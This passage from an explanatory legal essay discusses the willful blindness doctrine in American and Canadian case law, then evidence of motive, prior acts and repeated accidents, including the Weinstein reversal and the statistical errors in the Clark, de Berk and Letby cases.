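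The Code's rule is narrower than the *Jewell* instruction in these respects but broader in another, since it does not require that the defendant avoided learning the truth. Under the Code, a courier who is aware of a high probability that he is carrying drugs knows about them even if the trunk is locked and he has no chance to look. The drafters confined the rule to existing facts and kept the stricter requirement of practical certainty for results.

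### The two requirements in *Global-Tech*

The U.S. Supreme Court set out a general test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a civil case about deep fryers. SEB, a French company, had patented a fryer whose outside stayed cool. In 1997 the American company Sunbeam asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not tell him it had copied SEB's design. He failed to find SEB's patent and wrote a letter clearing the product. When SEB sued, it had to prove that Pentalpha knew it was encouraging its customers to infringe a patent.

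A lower court had ruled that it was enough for Pentalpha to have deliberately disregarded a known risk. The Supreme Court held 8–1 that this standard was too low. Justice Alito wrote that a willfully blind defendant must subjectively believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. He said this test is stricter than recklessness.

The Court nonetheless upheld the verdict against Pentalpha because a jury could have found from the evidence that both requirements were met. For the belief requirement, it relied on Pentalpha's market research, the growing sales of SEB's fryer and Pentalpha's decision to copy almost all of it. These suggest that Pentalpha thought the technology was new and valuable, and companies usually patent such technology.

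As evidence of avoidance, the Court cited Pentalpha's decision to copy a fryer made for a foreign market. Such products usually carry no American patent markings, and Pentalpha's chief executive, John Sham, knew this because he held numerous American patents himself. Sham also had not told the lawyer about SEB's design. Asked whether the lawyer would have done better with that information, Sham said only that a patent search is not an "easy job". The Court could think of no reason for withholding the information except to prepare "a claim of plausible deniability".

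The company's silence towards the lawyer is much better evidence than its purchase of the fryer in Hong Kong. A Hong Kong company studying a fryer for innocent reasons would probably buy it there too, but an honest company that pays for a patent search has every reason to tell the searcher which product it copied. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 in 100 companies that wanted a search to fail would omit this, compared with 2 in 100 honest companies. The likelihood ratio for the silence is then 25. If 95 in 100 of the first group and 90 in 100 of the second would buy the fryer locally, the ratio for the purchase is only about 1.06.

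Kennedy dissented again, thirty-five years after *Jewell*. He objected that the Court, in a civil case and without hearing from criminal defence lawyers, appeared to be adopting the doctrine for all federal crimes that require knowledge. He also wanted the appeal court to review the evidence, which ran to more than a thousand pages of transcript. The Court decided only what a jury could have found about Pentalpha, because the trial judge had not instructed the actual jurors on the new test.

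### Motive and honest belief

In *United States v. Heredia* (2007), the Ninth Circuit considered whether it matters if a person avoids the truth for reasons other than escaping punishment. Carmen Heredia was driving her aunt Belia's car through Arizona, with her mother, another aunt and her two children, when Border Patrol agents found 349 pounds of marijuana in the trunk. Before setting off, she had noticed a smell of detergent and asked Belia about it, but did not believe Belia's answer that she had spilled fabric softener. Heredia's mother was nervous and carried a lot of cash, although she was not working. Heredia testified that she did not suspect drugs until she had passed the last exit before the checkpoint, when it was too dangerous to pull over.

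The defendant argued that jurors should have to find that she had avoided the truth in order to have a defence if she were prosecuted, as some earlier courts had required. The majority rejected this requirement because it thought the word "deliberately" already protected drivers in the situation she described, since someone who fails to investigate because of danger or coercion has not deliberately chosen ignorance.

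Judge Kleinfeld, who agreed only with the result, thought this protection far too weak. He said the majority's rule would make criminals of FedEx, which saves time and money by not opening packages, and of a son who puts his mother's suitcase in his car without checking it for marijuana. The majority had a good answer about FedEx, which was that only a tiny percentage of packages contain drugs, so the company is not aware of a high probability that any particular package does. The majority added that a carrier should be liable if it ignores a package leaking white powder.

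The suitcase case is harder, because the son may be almost sure what his mother has packed. But he would also be guilty if he opened the suitcase, saw the marijuana and drove on. If convicting him seems wrong, the problem may be a drug law that is harsh on helpful relatives. He can refuse to carry the suitcase, so the rule doesn't require him to search through her clothes.

Canadian courts describe the belief more loosely and put more weight on the refusal to inquire. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Sansregret* (1985), a man broke into his former girlfriend's home at night with a butcher knife, ordered her to strip and tied her hands. Out of fear, she pretended to relent and agreed to sex. He knew she had complained to the police about a similar incident. The trial judge acquitted him of rape, finding that he honestly believed she consented, but an appeal court convicted him.

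The Supreme Court upheld the conviction, holding that a man cannot preserve an honest belief by blinding himself to the effect of his threats. The test, as quoted in Alexi's *Recklessness and wilful blindness*, covers a person who sees the need for an inquiry but does not make it "because he does not wish to know the truth". Under the Model Penal Code, by contrast, a person who actually believes that a fact does not exist does not have knowledge of it.

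The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Briscoe (M.E.) et al* (2010) applied the doctrine of willful blindness to a man who had helped a killer. York University's *Prosecutorial Pragmatism in R. v. Briscoe* (2010) recounts that Joseph Laboucan had told Michael Briscoe and other friends that he wished to kill someone that day. Briscoe drove Laboucan and a thirteen-year-old girl, Nina Courtepatte, to a golf course, where Laboucan took part in her rape and murder. Briscoe's statements to police indicated that he had not wanted to know Laboucan's plans. The trial judge acquitted him because the prosecution had not proved that he knew, but never considered willful blindness. The Supreme Court agreed that this omission was an error and upheld an order for a new trial.

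The tests differ as follows:

| | What the person must believe | Avoidance | Honest belief that the fact is false | Motive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model Penal Code | High probability | Not required | Rules out knowledge | Irrelevant |
| *Global-Tech* | High probability | Deliberate actions | Not mentioned in the test | Not mentioned in the test |
| *Heredia* | High probability | Deliberate avoidance | Rules out knowledge | No need to prove a wish for a defence |
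| *Briscoe* and *Sansregret* | Suspicion that makes him see a need to inquire | Deliberate decision not to inquire | No defence if he preserved it by willful blindness | He does not wish to know the truth |

The Canadian wording could cover someone who thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance that a car contains drugs, since that is enough to see the need to ask. But the judges in *Briscoe* also cited the English scholar Glanville Williams, who would limit the doctrine to cases where it can almost be said that the defendant actually knew.

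### Proving that someone avoided the truth

Under the doctrine of willful blindness, the prosecution does not have to prove that a courier was certain, but it must still prove two facts about his mind, usually by circumstantial evidence. To show what he believed, prosecutors point to what he noticed, such as a strange smell, an unusually high payment or an offer from a stranger who gives only a first name. The reaction of Jewell's friend is useful evidence because he heard the same offer and found it suspicious. But Jewell may have been less alert than his friend and, as in *Smith*, what someone else would have noticed does not prove what the defendant noticed.

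To prove avoidance, prosecutors need evidence that the defendant knew he had a way of learning the truth and declined to use it because he preferred not to know. The timing of the suspicion can be decisive. If Heredia became suspicious when Belia told her about the fabric softener, she could have asked another question or refused to drive. If she became suspicious only after the last exit, her failure to stop might have been ordinary caution. Her lawyer also pointed out that her key did not open the trunk. Kleinfeld still thought the evidence sufficient, partly because Heredia's husband had opened the trunk while she was there and could have looked, and she never asked her mother or Belia whether there were drugs in the car.

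A defendant's failure to ask questions is, on its own, weak evidence of deliberate ignorance. People with no suspicions rarely ask whether a borrowed car contains drugs, and people with suspicions may keep quiet because they are afraid or do not want to insult a relative. The failure is stronger evidence when asking would have been easy and natural, and stronger still when the defendant prevents others from telling him. The Supreme Court of Canada said in *Briscoe* that willful blindness is "not simply a failure to inquire" but deliberate ignorance, and Briscoe's own statements were unusually direct evidence of it.

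American courts have not settled whether a deliberate failure to ask is enough to substitute for knowledge. *Global-Tech* refers to "deliberate actions" and "active efforts", which suggests that the defendant must do more than fail to ask. O'Toole (2011), in *Patently Unusual*, argued that few if any courts had previously required this, and predicted that judges would have to rewrite many of their model instructions and use the doctrine less often. As a defence lawyer, O'Toole had an interest in that reading, but it fits the Court's words.

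The Ninth Circuit still uses broader language. Its model instruction *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, on a page last updated in August 2026, requires only that the defendant "deliberately avoided learning the truth". Under it, negligence, carelessness and foolishness are not enough, but it does not mention recklessness, which O'Toole wanted judges to exclude in plain words. The accompanying comment supports using the instruction in cases about health care fraud, asbestos in condominium ceilings and, in 2023, chemical analogues of banned drugs. The Ninth Circuit (2017) also upheld the conviction of a man who had tried to bring two drug-filled wheels of cheese into the country, after the trial judge gave a deliberate ignorance instruction.

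In an unpublished 2016 decision that does not set a precedent, the Ninth Circuit went as far as to say that failing to inquire could amount to deliberate ignorance. Strangers had offered a man $200 to unload unidentified cargo from a boat. He rode for hours in a van to a deserted beach at midnight, and a witness testified that people in the van had talked audibly about unloading marijuana. A jury could reasonably decide that he had chosen not to ask. The result seems right, but it depends mostly on the conversation, and if he heard and understood it, he had actual knowledge rather than deliberate ignorance.

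Willful blindness and knowledge often overlap, so courts must decide when a judge should mention willful blindness to the jury at all. The judges in *Heredia* said that the evidence must allow a rational jury to find willful blindness even after rejecting the case for actual knowledge. A handout published by the Vermont Legislature quotes a similar test from *United States v. Rodriguez* (1993), where a woman had carried a suitcase of drugs. Under that test, a judge should give the instruction only if the evidence could convince a rational juror, beyond reasonable doubt, that the defendant thought the fact highly probable and deliberately chose not to confirm it. O'Toole warns that jurors may otherwise use the instruction as a shortcut, especially in fraud cases, where a manager may be ignorant just because he supervises many people badly.

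### Whether the willfully blind are as culpable as those who know

*Jewell* illustrates the moral case for the doctrine. If Jewell had opened the compartment, he would have been a smuggler, and it seems odd that he should be better off for guessing what was inside and leaving it shut. According to *Sentencing* (2017), a Canadian blog post, courts there sometimes call willful blindness a lesser form of guilt but generally do not give lighter sentences for it. American judges have mostly supported the claim that willful blindness is as culpable as knowledge by citing legal scholars who agree, not evidence of how ordinary people compare the two.

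One objection is that the doctrine punishes recklessness as if it were knowledge. Suppose two couriers each think it 90 per cent likely that there are drugs in the trunk, but only one has a key, and he decides not to use it. Both take the same risk of smuggling drugs, but under *Global-Tech* only the courier with the key can be willfully blind. If he deserves to be treated as knowing and the other does not, the reason must be that he avoided finding out.

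Williams thought deliberate ignorance could substitute for knowledge because a willfully blind person intends "to cheat the administration of justice". This fairly describes someone who arranges his ignorance as a defence, but cheating the courts is a different wrong from carrying drugs. A better justification is that a courier who turns down an easy chance to learn the truth is often willing to carry the drugs whatever he finds. If he would have driven on after opening the trunk, he is as committed to smuggling as a courier who knows. But if he would have turned back, his ignorance affected what he did, and calling him equally culpable is less convincing. The standard instructions do not require jurors to decide which he would have done.

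People also avoid knowledge for different reasons. In his *Global-Tech* dissent, Kennedy cites David Luban and Deborah Hellman and asks whether a lawyer who knowingly helps a client lie in court is no worse than one who avoids learning that the client is lying. The second lawyer may be protecting himself, but he may also think that clients will speak less freely if their lawyers interrogate them. Kennedy suggests that culpability may depend on such reasons.

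The majority in *Heredia* replied that a good motive does not negate knowledge. That is true of actual knowledge, since a man who carries drugs to help his sick mother still knows what he is carrying. It is also true of willful blindness if willful blindness is a kind of knowledge, as the Model Penal Code treats it. But then it is hard to see why avoidance should matter, since the person's belief is the same whether or not he avoids the truth. If willful blindness is instead a substitute for knowledge that courts accept because it is equally culpable, the person's reasons for avoiding the truth are relevant. The *Heredia* rule requires avoidance but disregards the motive for it, so neither justification fully supports the rule.

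Even if deliberate ignorance is as bad as knowledge, the legislature may have chosen to punish only knowledge. Kennedy cites a 1994 article by Douglas Husak and Craig Callender that connects the "equal culpability" thesis with the principle of legality, which requires the law to define crimes in advance. Judge Graber made a related argument for the four dissenters in *Heredia*. Congress had written "knowing, or having reasonable cause to believe" into other parts of the same drug statute, so it could have used broader wording here. The majority answered that this phrase sets a lower, objective standard, whereas willful blindness depends on what the defendant actually believed. That answers the argument about wording, but the majority's other argument, that Congress had left *Jewell* alone for thirty years, is weaker because legislatures leave court decisions alone for many reasons.

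Graber and Kennedy both thought that jurors could usually find knowledge by ordinary inference, without the doctrine. Graber's example is a husband who comes home at one in the morning every Friday, will not say where he has been and leaves shirts with lipstick stains in the laundry. His wife knows that he is having an affair even if she refuses to check. Jurors can reason about a courier in the same way, sometimes with the help of experts on what couriers usually know. Kleinfeld objected that if judges never gave the deliberate ignorance instruction, jurors who asked what "knowing" meant would get no answer. A judge could answer his objection by telling jurors, as the Model Penal Code does, that a person can know a fact without being certain of it, but does not know it if he actually believes the opposite. Under that instruction, a jury could convict Jewell if it thought he was nearly sure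 about the compartment. Legislatures would decide whether to punish couriers who only suspected something.

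## Motive, prior acts and repeated accidents

Prosecutors often support a claim of intent with evidence from outside the crime, such as what the defendant stood to gain or had done on other occasions. Judges admit evidence of motive fairly freely but are warier of past misconduct, because jurors may convict a defendant for being the sort of person who commits crimes. The hardest cases are those in which the main sign that anyone meant harm is repetition, as when a husband loses three wives to drowning or babies keep collapsing on one nurse's shifts.

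### What a motive proves

A motive is evidence of intent because people are more likely to cause a result deliberately when it benefits them. Its strength depends on how many innocent people have the same motive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 in 100 husbands who murder their wives stand to collect life insurance, as do 30 in 100 whose wives die in accidents. The likelihood ratio for the insurance is only 2. But if 20 in 100 of the murderers took out the policy in the week before the death, compared with 1 in 1,000 of the other husbands, the likelihood ratio for such a recent policy is 200.

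Few crimes include a motive in their definition. A son who gives his dying mother a fatal overdose out of pity and a son who does it to inherit her house both intend to kill her, and both are guilty of murder. If prosecutors always had to prove a motive, they could not convict a killer whose reasons nobody could discover. Some hate crimes are exceptions, since they can depend on hostility towards a group. Terrorism in English law is another exception, since it requires an aim to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause.

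The absence of a motive is usually weak evidence of innocence. With the same invented numbers, 40 in 100 murderers and 70 in 100 innocent husbands have no insurance to collect, a ratio of about 0.57. Failure to find a motive is even weaker evidence, because a killer has good reason to hide one. The absence of a motive matters more when the alleged crime took planning and risk than when a man hit someone during an argument, because people rarely plan and take risks without a reason.

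### The ban on character reasoning

In American federal courts, Rule 404(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars evidence of another crime, wrong or act if a party offers it to prove someone's character and so show that the person acted in line with it on the occasion in question. Courts may admit the same evidence for a different purpose, such as proving motive, opportunity, intent, preparation, plan, knowledge, identity, absence of mistake or lack of accident. Many states have similar rules.

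Judges exclude evidence of past crimes even though it is relevant. A man with five burglary convictions is far more likely than the average person to commit a burglary. *Francois Browne v. State of Maryland* (Maryland Courts, 2023) accepts that such evidence has probative value, but warns that jurors may give it too much weight or convict the defendant for being a "bad person". The second danger would exist even if jurors weighed the evidence perfectly. A juror who thinks a man with such a record belongs in prison anyway will worry less about convicting him wrongly, and so will demand less proof.

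The permitted uses are easier to understand from examples:

- Knowledge. A courier whom customs officers once caught with drugs in a hidden compartment cannot easily claim that he had no idea what such compartments are for.
- Identity. In one Maryland case, someone broke into the homes of four elderly women within a year. All lived alone within walking distance of each other, and the intruder gagged and hog-tied every one of them. Few burglars work like this, so proof that a man committed one of the burglaries is strong evidence that he committed the others.
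- Absence of mistake. A parent charged with child abuse may say that an ordinary punishment turned out harsher than he meant. How he has punished the child before helps to show whether that is true.

Intent is the most troublesome item on the list of permitted purposes, since a prosecutor can offer almost any past crime as proof of it. Arguing that a defendant meant to do it now because he meant to do it then is still reasoning from character. Maryland's judges therefore require more than a statement that the evidence goes to intent. The issue must be genuinely in dispute, clear and convincing evidence must show that the defendant was involved in the other act, and the risk of unfair prejudice must not substantially outweigh the value of the evidence.

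England has largely given up the ban. Under section 101 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, evidence of a defendant's bad character can be admitted through any of seven "gateways". One covers important matters in issue between the prosecution and the defence, which under section 103 include whether the defendant has a propensity to commit offences of the kind charged. An English prosecutor may therefore argue that a man with five burglary convictions tends to burgle houses. If the defendant objects, the judge must exclude the evidence where it would make the trial too unfair. In *R v Hanson* (2005), the English Court of Appeal warned prosecutors not to use bad character simply to bolster a weak case.

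The American ban has large exceptions too. In sexual assault cases, the federal rules and those of some states, including California, let jurors consider a defendant's other sexual assaults as evidence of propensity. New York has no such general exception, which mattered in the case of Harvey Weinstein.

### The reversal of Weinstein's convictions

In 2020, a New York jury convicted Weinstein, a powerful film producer, of forcing oral sex on one woman in 2006 and of third-degree rape of another in 2013. It acquitted him of more serious charges, and the judge sentenced him to 23 years in prison. Three other women testified at the trial that he had sexually assaulted them, although he was not charged with those assaults. The judge told the jurors to consider this testimony when deciding whether he intended the charged acts and whether the complainants consented, but not to treat it as proof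 that he had a propensity to commit such crimes.

New York's highest court reversed Harvey Weinstein's convictions in April 2024. Rivera (2024), writing for the majority in *People v Weinstein*, held that the testimony of three other women about his assaults on them had no proper purpose. The first complainant had described saying no, kicking and pushing, and the second said he blocked the door and forced her to undress. Jurors who believed the complainants could not think he had mistaken this for consent, so they needed no further evidence of intent. If jurors did not believe them, the other women's accounts could help the prosecution only by suggesting that a man who had assaulted those three had probably assaulted these two as well, which Rivera called "pure propensity evidence".

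Russell and Mann (2024) report in *Court of Appeals Overturns Weinstein Criminal Conviction* that the court split four to three. The prosecution had argued that Weinstein might have thought the women were agreeing to sex in return for help with their careers, and that jurors might misread the women's later friendly messages to him. Rivera answered that an expert could explain why victims stay in touch with their attackers, and that the prosecution had called one. Judge Singas, dissenting, feared that the ruling would turn patterns of abuse into isolated disputes over credibility. Her examples included a restaurant manager who withholds tips unless employees perform sexual acts.

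*The People v. Harvey Weinstein* (Dwyer, 2024) says the dissenters wanted to enlarge the concept of relevance. That seems unfair, because the testimony was relevant in the ordinary sense. Rivera was persuasive about intent, but the real dispute was whether the complainants were telling the truth, and five women who independently describe similar assaults are harder to disbelieve than two. The majority's better argument is that the rule deliberately excludes some relevant evidence.

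The trial judge had also increased the danger of prejudice by ruling that, if Weinstein testified, prosecutors could ask him about a long list of other misconduct, including screaming at restaurant staff and abandoning a colleague by the side of a road in a foreign country. He did not testify. The appeal judges held that this ruling was also an error, partly because it undermined his right to give his own account.

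At a retrial in June 2025, jurors convicted Weinstein of the 2006 assault on Miriam Haley, according to The News International's *Harvey Weinstein's new request denied amid sexual assault conviction*. They acquitted him of a charge involving another woman and could not agree on the 2013 rape charge. Prosecutors dropped that charge in June 2026, after the complainant said she could not bear to testify again. PBS News' *Harvey Weinstein is sentenced to 15 years in prison* (2026) reports that a judge sentenced him in September 2026 for the assault on Haley.

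A California appeal court reached the opposite result on similar evidence. Newsday's *Harvey Weinstein's California rape conviction upheld* (2026) reports that the court approved testimony about uncharged assaults because state law allowed it, but ordered a new sentence for a different reason. The Los Angeles jury that heard this testimony acquitted Weinstein of one charge and failed to agree on others, so jurors who hear such evidence do not automatically convict.

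### Repeated accidents

Past events can also be evidence even if nobody has shown that any of them was a crime. Under the doctrine of chances, prosecutors argue that similar suspicious events have happened to one person too often to be innocent coincidences. *Browne* quotes an example from the American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore. A man hunting with a companion hears a bullet from the companion's gun pass his head, and puts it down to bad aim or a stumble. Soon afterwards it happens again, and the third bullet hits him. By then he will probably conclude that his companion is shooting at him on purpose.

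*Makin v Attorney General for New South Wales* (1894) applied this kind of reasoning to the deaths of several babies. John and Sarah Makin took in infants in Sydney for small payments, promising the mothers to raise them. Police found one of these babies buried in the yard of a house where the Makins had lived, and found other babies' bodies there and at the couple's other addresses. A single baby might easily have died of an illness, but that explanation was less likely for several. The Privy Council, which heard appeals from British colonies, upheld the use of the other bodies as evidence. Lord Herschell said that prosecutors may not use other crimes to show that the accused is the kind of person likely to have committed this one, but may use them if those crimes bear on whether the acts in question were "designed or accidental".

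In *Rex v. Smith* (1915), George Joseph Smith was tried for murdering Bessie Mundy, who had drowned in her bath in 1912. He had gone through a marriage ceremony with her while already married. Two more women, Alice Burnham and Margaret Lofty, drowned in their baths in 1913 and 1914, each soon after "marrying" him. Inquests had treated all three deaths as accidents. The prosecution told the jury about all three, the jury convicted Smith, and the Court of Criminal Appeal upheld the verdict. Besides the coincidence, there was evidence of motive, since Smith stood to gain from a will or an insurance policy each time.

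The prosecution in *United States v. Woods* (1973) relied much more heavily on repetition. As *Browne* recounts, an eight-month-old boy was healthy when he was placed with Woods, his foster mother, but then had several episodes of cyanosis, in which a lack of oxygen turns the skin blue, and died. Nine other children had had such episodes in her care, and seven of them died. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted that no single child's case was enough to prove her guilt, but it upheld her conviction two to one because it thought so many accidents or natural deaths were extremely unlikely.

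### The arithmetic of coincidence

A remote chance of innocent coincidence does not by itself make guilt likely, because repeat killers are also very rare. Jurors have to compare two unlikely explanations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a man's three wives have drowned:

- An innocent man's wife drowns in her bath with a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the three deaths are independent, the probability of all three is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in a trillion.
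- One man in 10 million is a repeat killer of this kind, and such a man has a 1 in 10 chance of leaving exactly this pattern of three deaths. The probability that a man is such a killer *and* leaves the pattern is 1/10,000,000 × 1/10, or 1 in 100 million.

Almost all men are innocent, so the prior probability of innocence is close enough to 1 to ignore. Killing is 10,000 times as probable as the innocent explanation. The same comparison applied to the first death alone would give much less reason for suspicion.

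The result depends heavily on assuming that the deaths are independent. Suppose instead that the deaths are of babies in one family, and an inherited disorder could cause them all. The first innocent death still has a probability of 1 in 10,000, but once it has happened, each later one has a probability of 1 in 10. Three innocent deaths now have a probability of 1/10,000 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 in a million. If the figures for killing stay the same, the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of innocence.

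A possible shared cause matters even if jurors are not confident that it exists. Suppose there is only a 1 in 100 chance that innocent deaths in this family would be linked in this way. The probability of three innocent deaths is then about 1/100 × 1/1,000,000, or 1 in 100 million, which is the same as for killing. Even this small chance of a link reduces the odds in favour of killing from 10,000 to 1 to even. An expert who multiplies the probabilities of the separate deaths is therefore treating it as certain, often without saying so, that no such link exists.

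Shared causes can be human as well as medical. If several accusers have talked to each other or read the same newspaper story, their accounts are not independent, so their agreement is less remarkable than it looks, even if every accuser is sincere.

### Whether this is character reasoning in disguise

Under *Makin*, jurors may not reason that a man killed one person because he is the kind of man who kills, but *Smith* and *Woods* seem to invite similar reasoning. Edward Imwinkelried, an American evidence scholar, has long defended the doctrine against this charge. As *Browne* describes his account, jurors start from how rarely such events happen to anyone and infer only that one or more of the events were probably not accidents. Evidence about who was present can then lead them to the defendant. He argues that they never have to consider what kind of person the defendant is.

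Sean Sullivan, in a 2015 article on "phenomenal coincidence", also tried to show with probability theory that the inference could avoid propensity reasoning. Rothstein (2015), in *Comment*, replied that it cannot. He argues that propensity is a necessary step in the inference itself, not just that jurors will slip into thinking about character when the judge tells them not to.

The invented case of the three wives supports Rothstein. Suppose that no man is more disposed to kill than any other, and that each has a 1 in a million chance of murdering a given wife in her bath. If one wife drowns, the odds are 100 to 1 that it was an accident, because accidents are 100 times as common. If two more wives drown, three accidents are extremely unlikely, but a murder and two accidents is even less likely. The odds that the first wife died by accident are still 100 to 1. The later deaths make it more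 likely that she was murdered only if a man who has killed one wife is more likely than other men to kill the next.

The doctrine can still be legitimate despite this, because the link between the deaths can be a plan rather than a general taste for violence, and Rule 404(b) allows evidence of a plan. A man who marries women to drown them for money has a much more specific disposition than a man who gets into fights. Rothstein himself thinks the propensity involved is not necessarily the kind the ban is meant to exclude. He expects judges to reach sensible results if they admit strong evidence of this sort and exclude evidence that is weak or highly prejudicial.

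Jurors' attitude to the defendant also depends on whether the earlier events have already been established as crimes. If they hear that he has been convicted of killing someone, they may despise him from the start, but if they hear only that three women drowned, they have no reason to despise him until they infer that he killed them.

### Utah and Maryland

Utah's Supreme Court adopted the doctrine in *State v. Verde* (2012). Prosecutors charged a man with sexually abusing a boy and called other witnesses who said he had assaulted them too. The court reversed his conviction because prosecutors had offered this testimony to prove his intent, which was not really in dispute. But it accepted that such testimony might be admissible to rebut a claim that the boy had made up his story, since several people are unlikely to invent similar accusations against the same man independently. Prosecutors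 would have to show that the accusations were similar and independent, and that the defendant had faced them more often than people ordinarily do.

That is close to the argument for admitting the other women's testimony against Weinstein. Rothstein's objection applies to it, because the extra accusers make the first one more credible mainly by suggesting that the man tends to assault people. Utah's judges had trouble applying the doctrine in later cases. In *State v. Green* (2023), the court abandoned it as a separate test and told trial judges to return to the ordinary rules on prior acts and unfair prejudice.

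Maryland's courts disagreed about the doctrine within a single case. In July 2018, Francois Browne looked after his girlfriend's 17-month-old son, Zaray Gray, for part of a day. Zaray died that evening from blows to the abdomen. Five years earlier, Browne's own baby son Kendall had died from head injuries. After two mistrials, a jury acquitted Browne of murdering Kendall. He then entered a plea to fatal child abuse, conceding that the evidence was strong enough to convict him but not admitting the crime. At the trial over Zaray's death, the prosecution spent most of one of its three days on Kendall's death. The jury convicted Browne of murder.

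In 2022, Maryland's intermediate appeal court upheld the conviction by two votes to one. It reasoned that the doctrine of chances concerns how improbable the events are, not the defendant's character, so the usual restrictions on prior acts did not apply. The state's highest court reversed in November 2023 and ordered a new trial. In *Browne*, the court noted that the medical experts on both sides agreed that someone had beaten Zaray to death. There was no accident to disprove, and the only question was who had done it. Arguing that an innocent man is unlikely to be near two fatally beaten babies therefore amounted to arguing that a man who had killed one baby had probably killed another.

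The court left open whether the doctrine may be useful elsewhere. It distinguished *Woods* because the coincidence there first showed that the deaths were not natural, and only then pointed to Woods. The distinction is clear enough for a judge to apply, but it excludes some powerful evidence. Judge Watts, who dissented, noted that at most five people had the necessary access to Zaray, and two of them were children. If the three adults were equally likely suspects, and a fatal attack on an earlier child were 100 times as common among people who beat children to death as among other adults, Browne's history would raise the probability of his guilt from 33 to 98 per cent.

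Watts thought the similarities between the deaths were distinctive enough to identify Browne. The majority answered that unwitnessed beatings of infants are sadly common. The majority seems right that the deaths did not show a distinctive method, but Watts's point about the small group of suspects is still good. The majority's result makes sense only as a decision to exclude evidence that would often help jurors reach the truth, in order to protect defendants from being convicted on their records.

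### Statistical errors about infant deaths

English courts failed to seriously consider a shared cause in the case of Sally Clark, a solicitor whose two baby sons died suddenly in 1996 and 1998. At her 1999 trial, the paediatrician Sir Roy Meadow said the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. He had squared an estimate of 1 in 8,543 for a single unexplained death in an affluent, non-smoking household. The jury convicted her of murdering both boys.

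Meadow's calculation assumed that the deaths were independent, although brothers share genes and a home. His figure was supposed to be the chance that an innocent family would suffer two such deaths, but a juror could mistake it for the chance that Clark was innocent, an error known as the prosecutor's fallacy. Even if Meadow's figure of 1 in 73 million had been correct, the jury would have needed to know how often mothers murder two babies. If the rate were, hypothetically, 1 in 730 million families, innocence would be ten times as likely as guilt.

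The Royal Statistical Society publicly criticised the figure in 2001. The Court of Appeal quashed Clark's convictions in 2003, mainly because a pathologist had not disclosed laboratory results suggesting that one of the boys might have had a serious infection. The judges also indicated that the statistics alone would probably have been grounds to allow the appeal.

### Nurses and clusters of deaths

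Hospital cases add a selection problem. An investigator who starts with an alarming cluster of deaths and then looks for a nurse who was present will usually find one, because nurses work where patients die. If an innocent nurse had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being on duty for such a cluster at some point in her career, a country with 300,000 nurses would have about 30 innocent suspects.

The Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk became a suspect in 2001 after a baby died at a children's hospital in The Hague. A statistical expert told the court that the chance of a nurse being present at so many suspicious incidents by coincidence was 1 in 342 million. The calculation wrongly multiplied the results from different wards. This can make anyone look guilty, because a nurse with an ordinary 1 in 2 result on each of twenty wards would get about 1 in a million. The calculation also wrongly treated all nurses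 and shifts as alike.

The data were an even bigger problem, because staff had searched for suspicious incidents after they began to suspect De Berk, and her presence could influence whether an incident counted as suspicious. Statisticians who later corrected for such errors calculated far higher probabilities of coincidence, some above 1 in 100. In 2004 an appeal court said it was not relying on the statistics, but it still convicted her of seven murders and three attempted murders. It treated two poisonings as proved and required less evidence for the rest, so a mistake about those two would also affect the other findings. Dutch judges reopened the case in 2008 and acquitted her in 2010, after experts found that natural causes could explain the deaths.

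The Royal Statistical Society's 2022 report *Healthcare Serial Killer or Coincidence?* explains how to avoid these mistakes. Investigators should define suspicious events by criteria that do not depend on who was present, and the experts who review medical records should not know which nurse is under suspicion. Investigators should also examine other possible reasons for a cluster, such as sicker patients or changes in staffing, and bring in independent statisticians early. These precautions would still allow investigators to catch a real killer, and any pattern that remained would be much better evidence.

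The case of Colin Norris, a nurse in Leeds, England, shows how hard it is to settle the innocent rate. He is serving a life sentence for murdering four elderly patients with insulin and attempting to murder a fifth. The Justice Gap's *‘Kafkaesque’* reports that prosecutors called the likelihood of four random fatal incidents of hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar) "vanishingly small". His supporters reply that frail old people can develop it naturally or from ordinary medicines. If so, a cluster in such patients is much less surprising. Prosecution experts say the hypoglycaemia in Norris's patients kept returning despite glucose treatment, which they regard as unlike the natural kind. The Court of Appeal dismissed his latest appeal in June 2025, and his lawyers say it ignored important arguments.

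### The Letby case

There are similar disputes about the case of Lucy Letby, a neonatal nurse at the Countess of Chester Hospital in England. *CPS decision not to charge Lucy Letby over six more babies upheld*, by Henrys, reports that she is serving 15 whole-life terms for murdering seven babies and trying to kill seven more in 2015 and 2016. The Court of Appeal twice refused her permission to appeal in 2024, and she maintains that she is innocent.

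At Lucy Letby's first trial, prosecutors showed the jury a chart on which she was the only nurse present for every incident charged. Critics object that the chart left out other deaths and collapses on the unit, so it could not show whether her presence was unusual. This is a good objection to the chart, but the prosecution also relied on medical experts, who said that someone had harmed individual babies, for example by injecting air or giving them insulin. The pattern of shifts is very weak evidence if the babies died naturally, but it is strong evidence of who was responsible if those diagnoses are right and the doctors reached them without knowing who was on duty.

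Letby's lawyers dispute the diagnoses. Her barrister says in The Justice Gap's *CPS says no charges against Lucy Letby in relation to further allegations* that they have sent 31 reports by 26 experts to the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), which investigates possible miscarriages of justice. An international panel of doctors blames poor care and natural causes. The number of experts is not decisive, since lawyers choose whose reports to submit. But jurors heard little of this medical case because the defence called no medical expert at her first trial.

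Peter Hindmarsh, a specialist in children's hormones, told the jury at Letby's trial that two babies had probably been poisoned with insulin through their intravenous fluid bags. UA.News' *UK expert in Letby case barred from clinical practice*, relaying a Guardian investigation, reports that a London hospital trust barred him from treating patients in March 2023, during the trial. The trust had concerns about the safety of his work, including his advice on insulin. The jury never learned of this. Letby's lawyers knew that the medical regulator was investigating him, but not that the trust had barred him.

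The information might have damaged Hindmarsh's credibility with the jury, but it does not show that he misread the babies' blood tests. The separate claim that this type of test can give false results matters more, because it would affect any expert's conclusion. Even if both babies did receive insulin, jurors still had to decide who gave it to them, and for that they had to return to the question of who was on duty.

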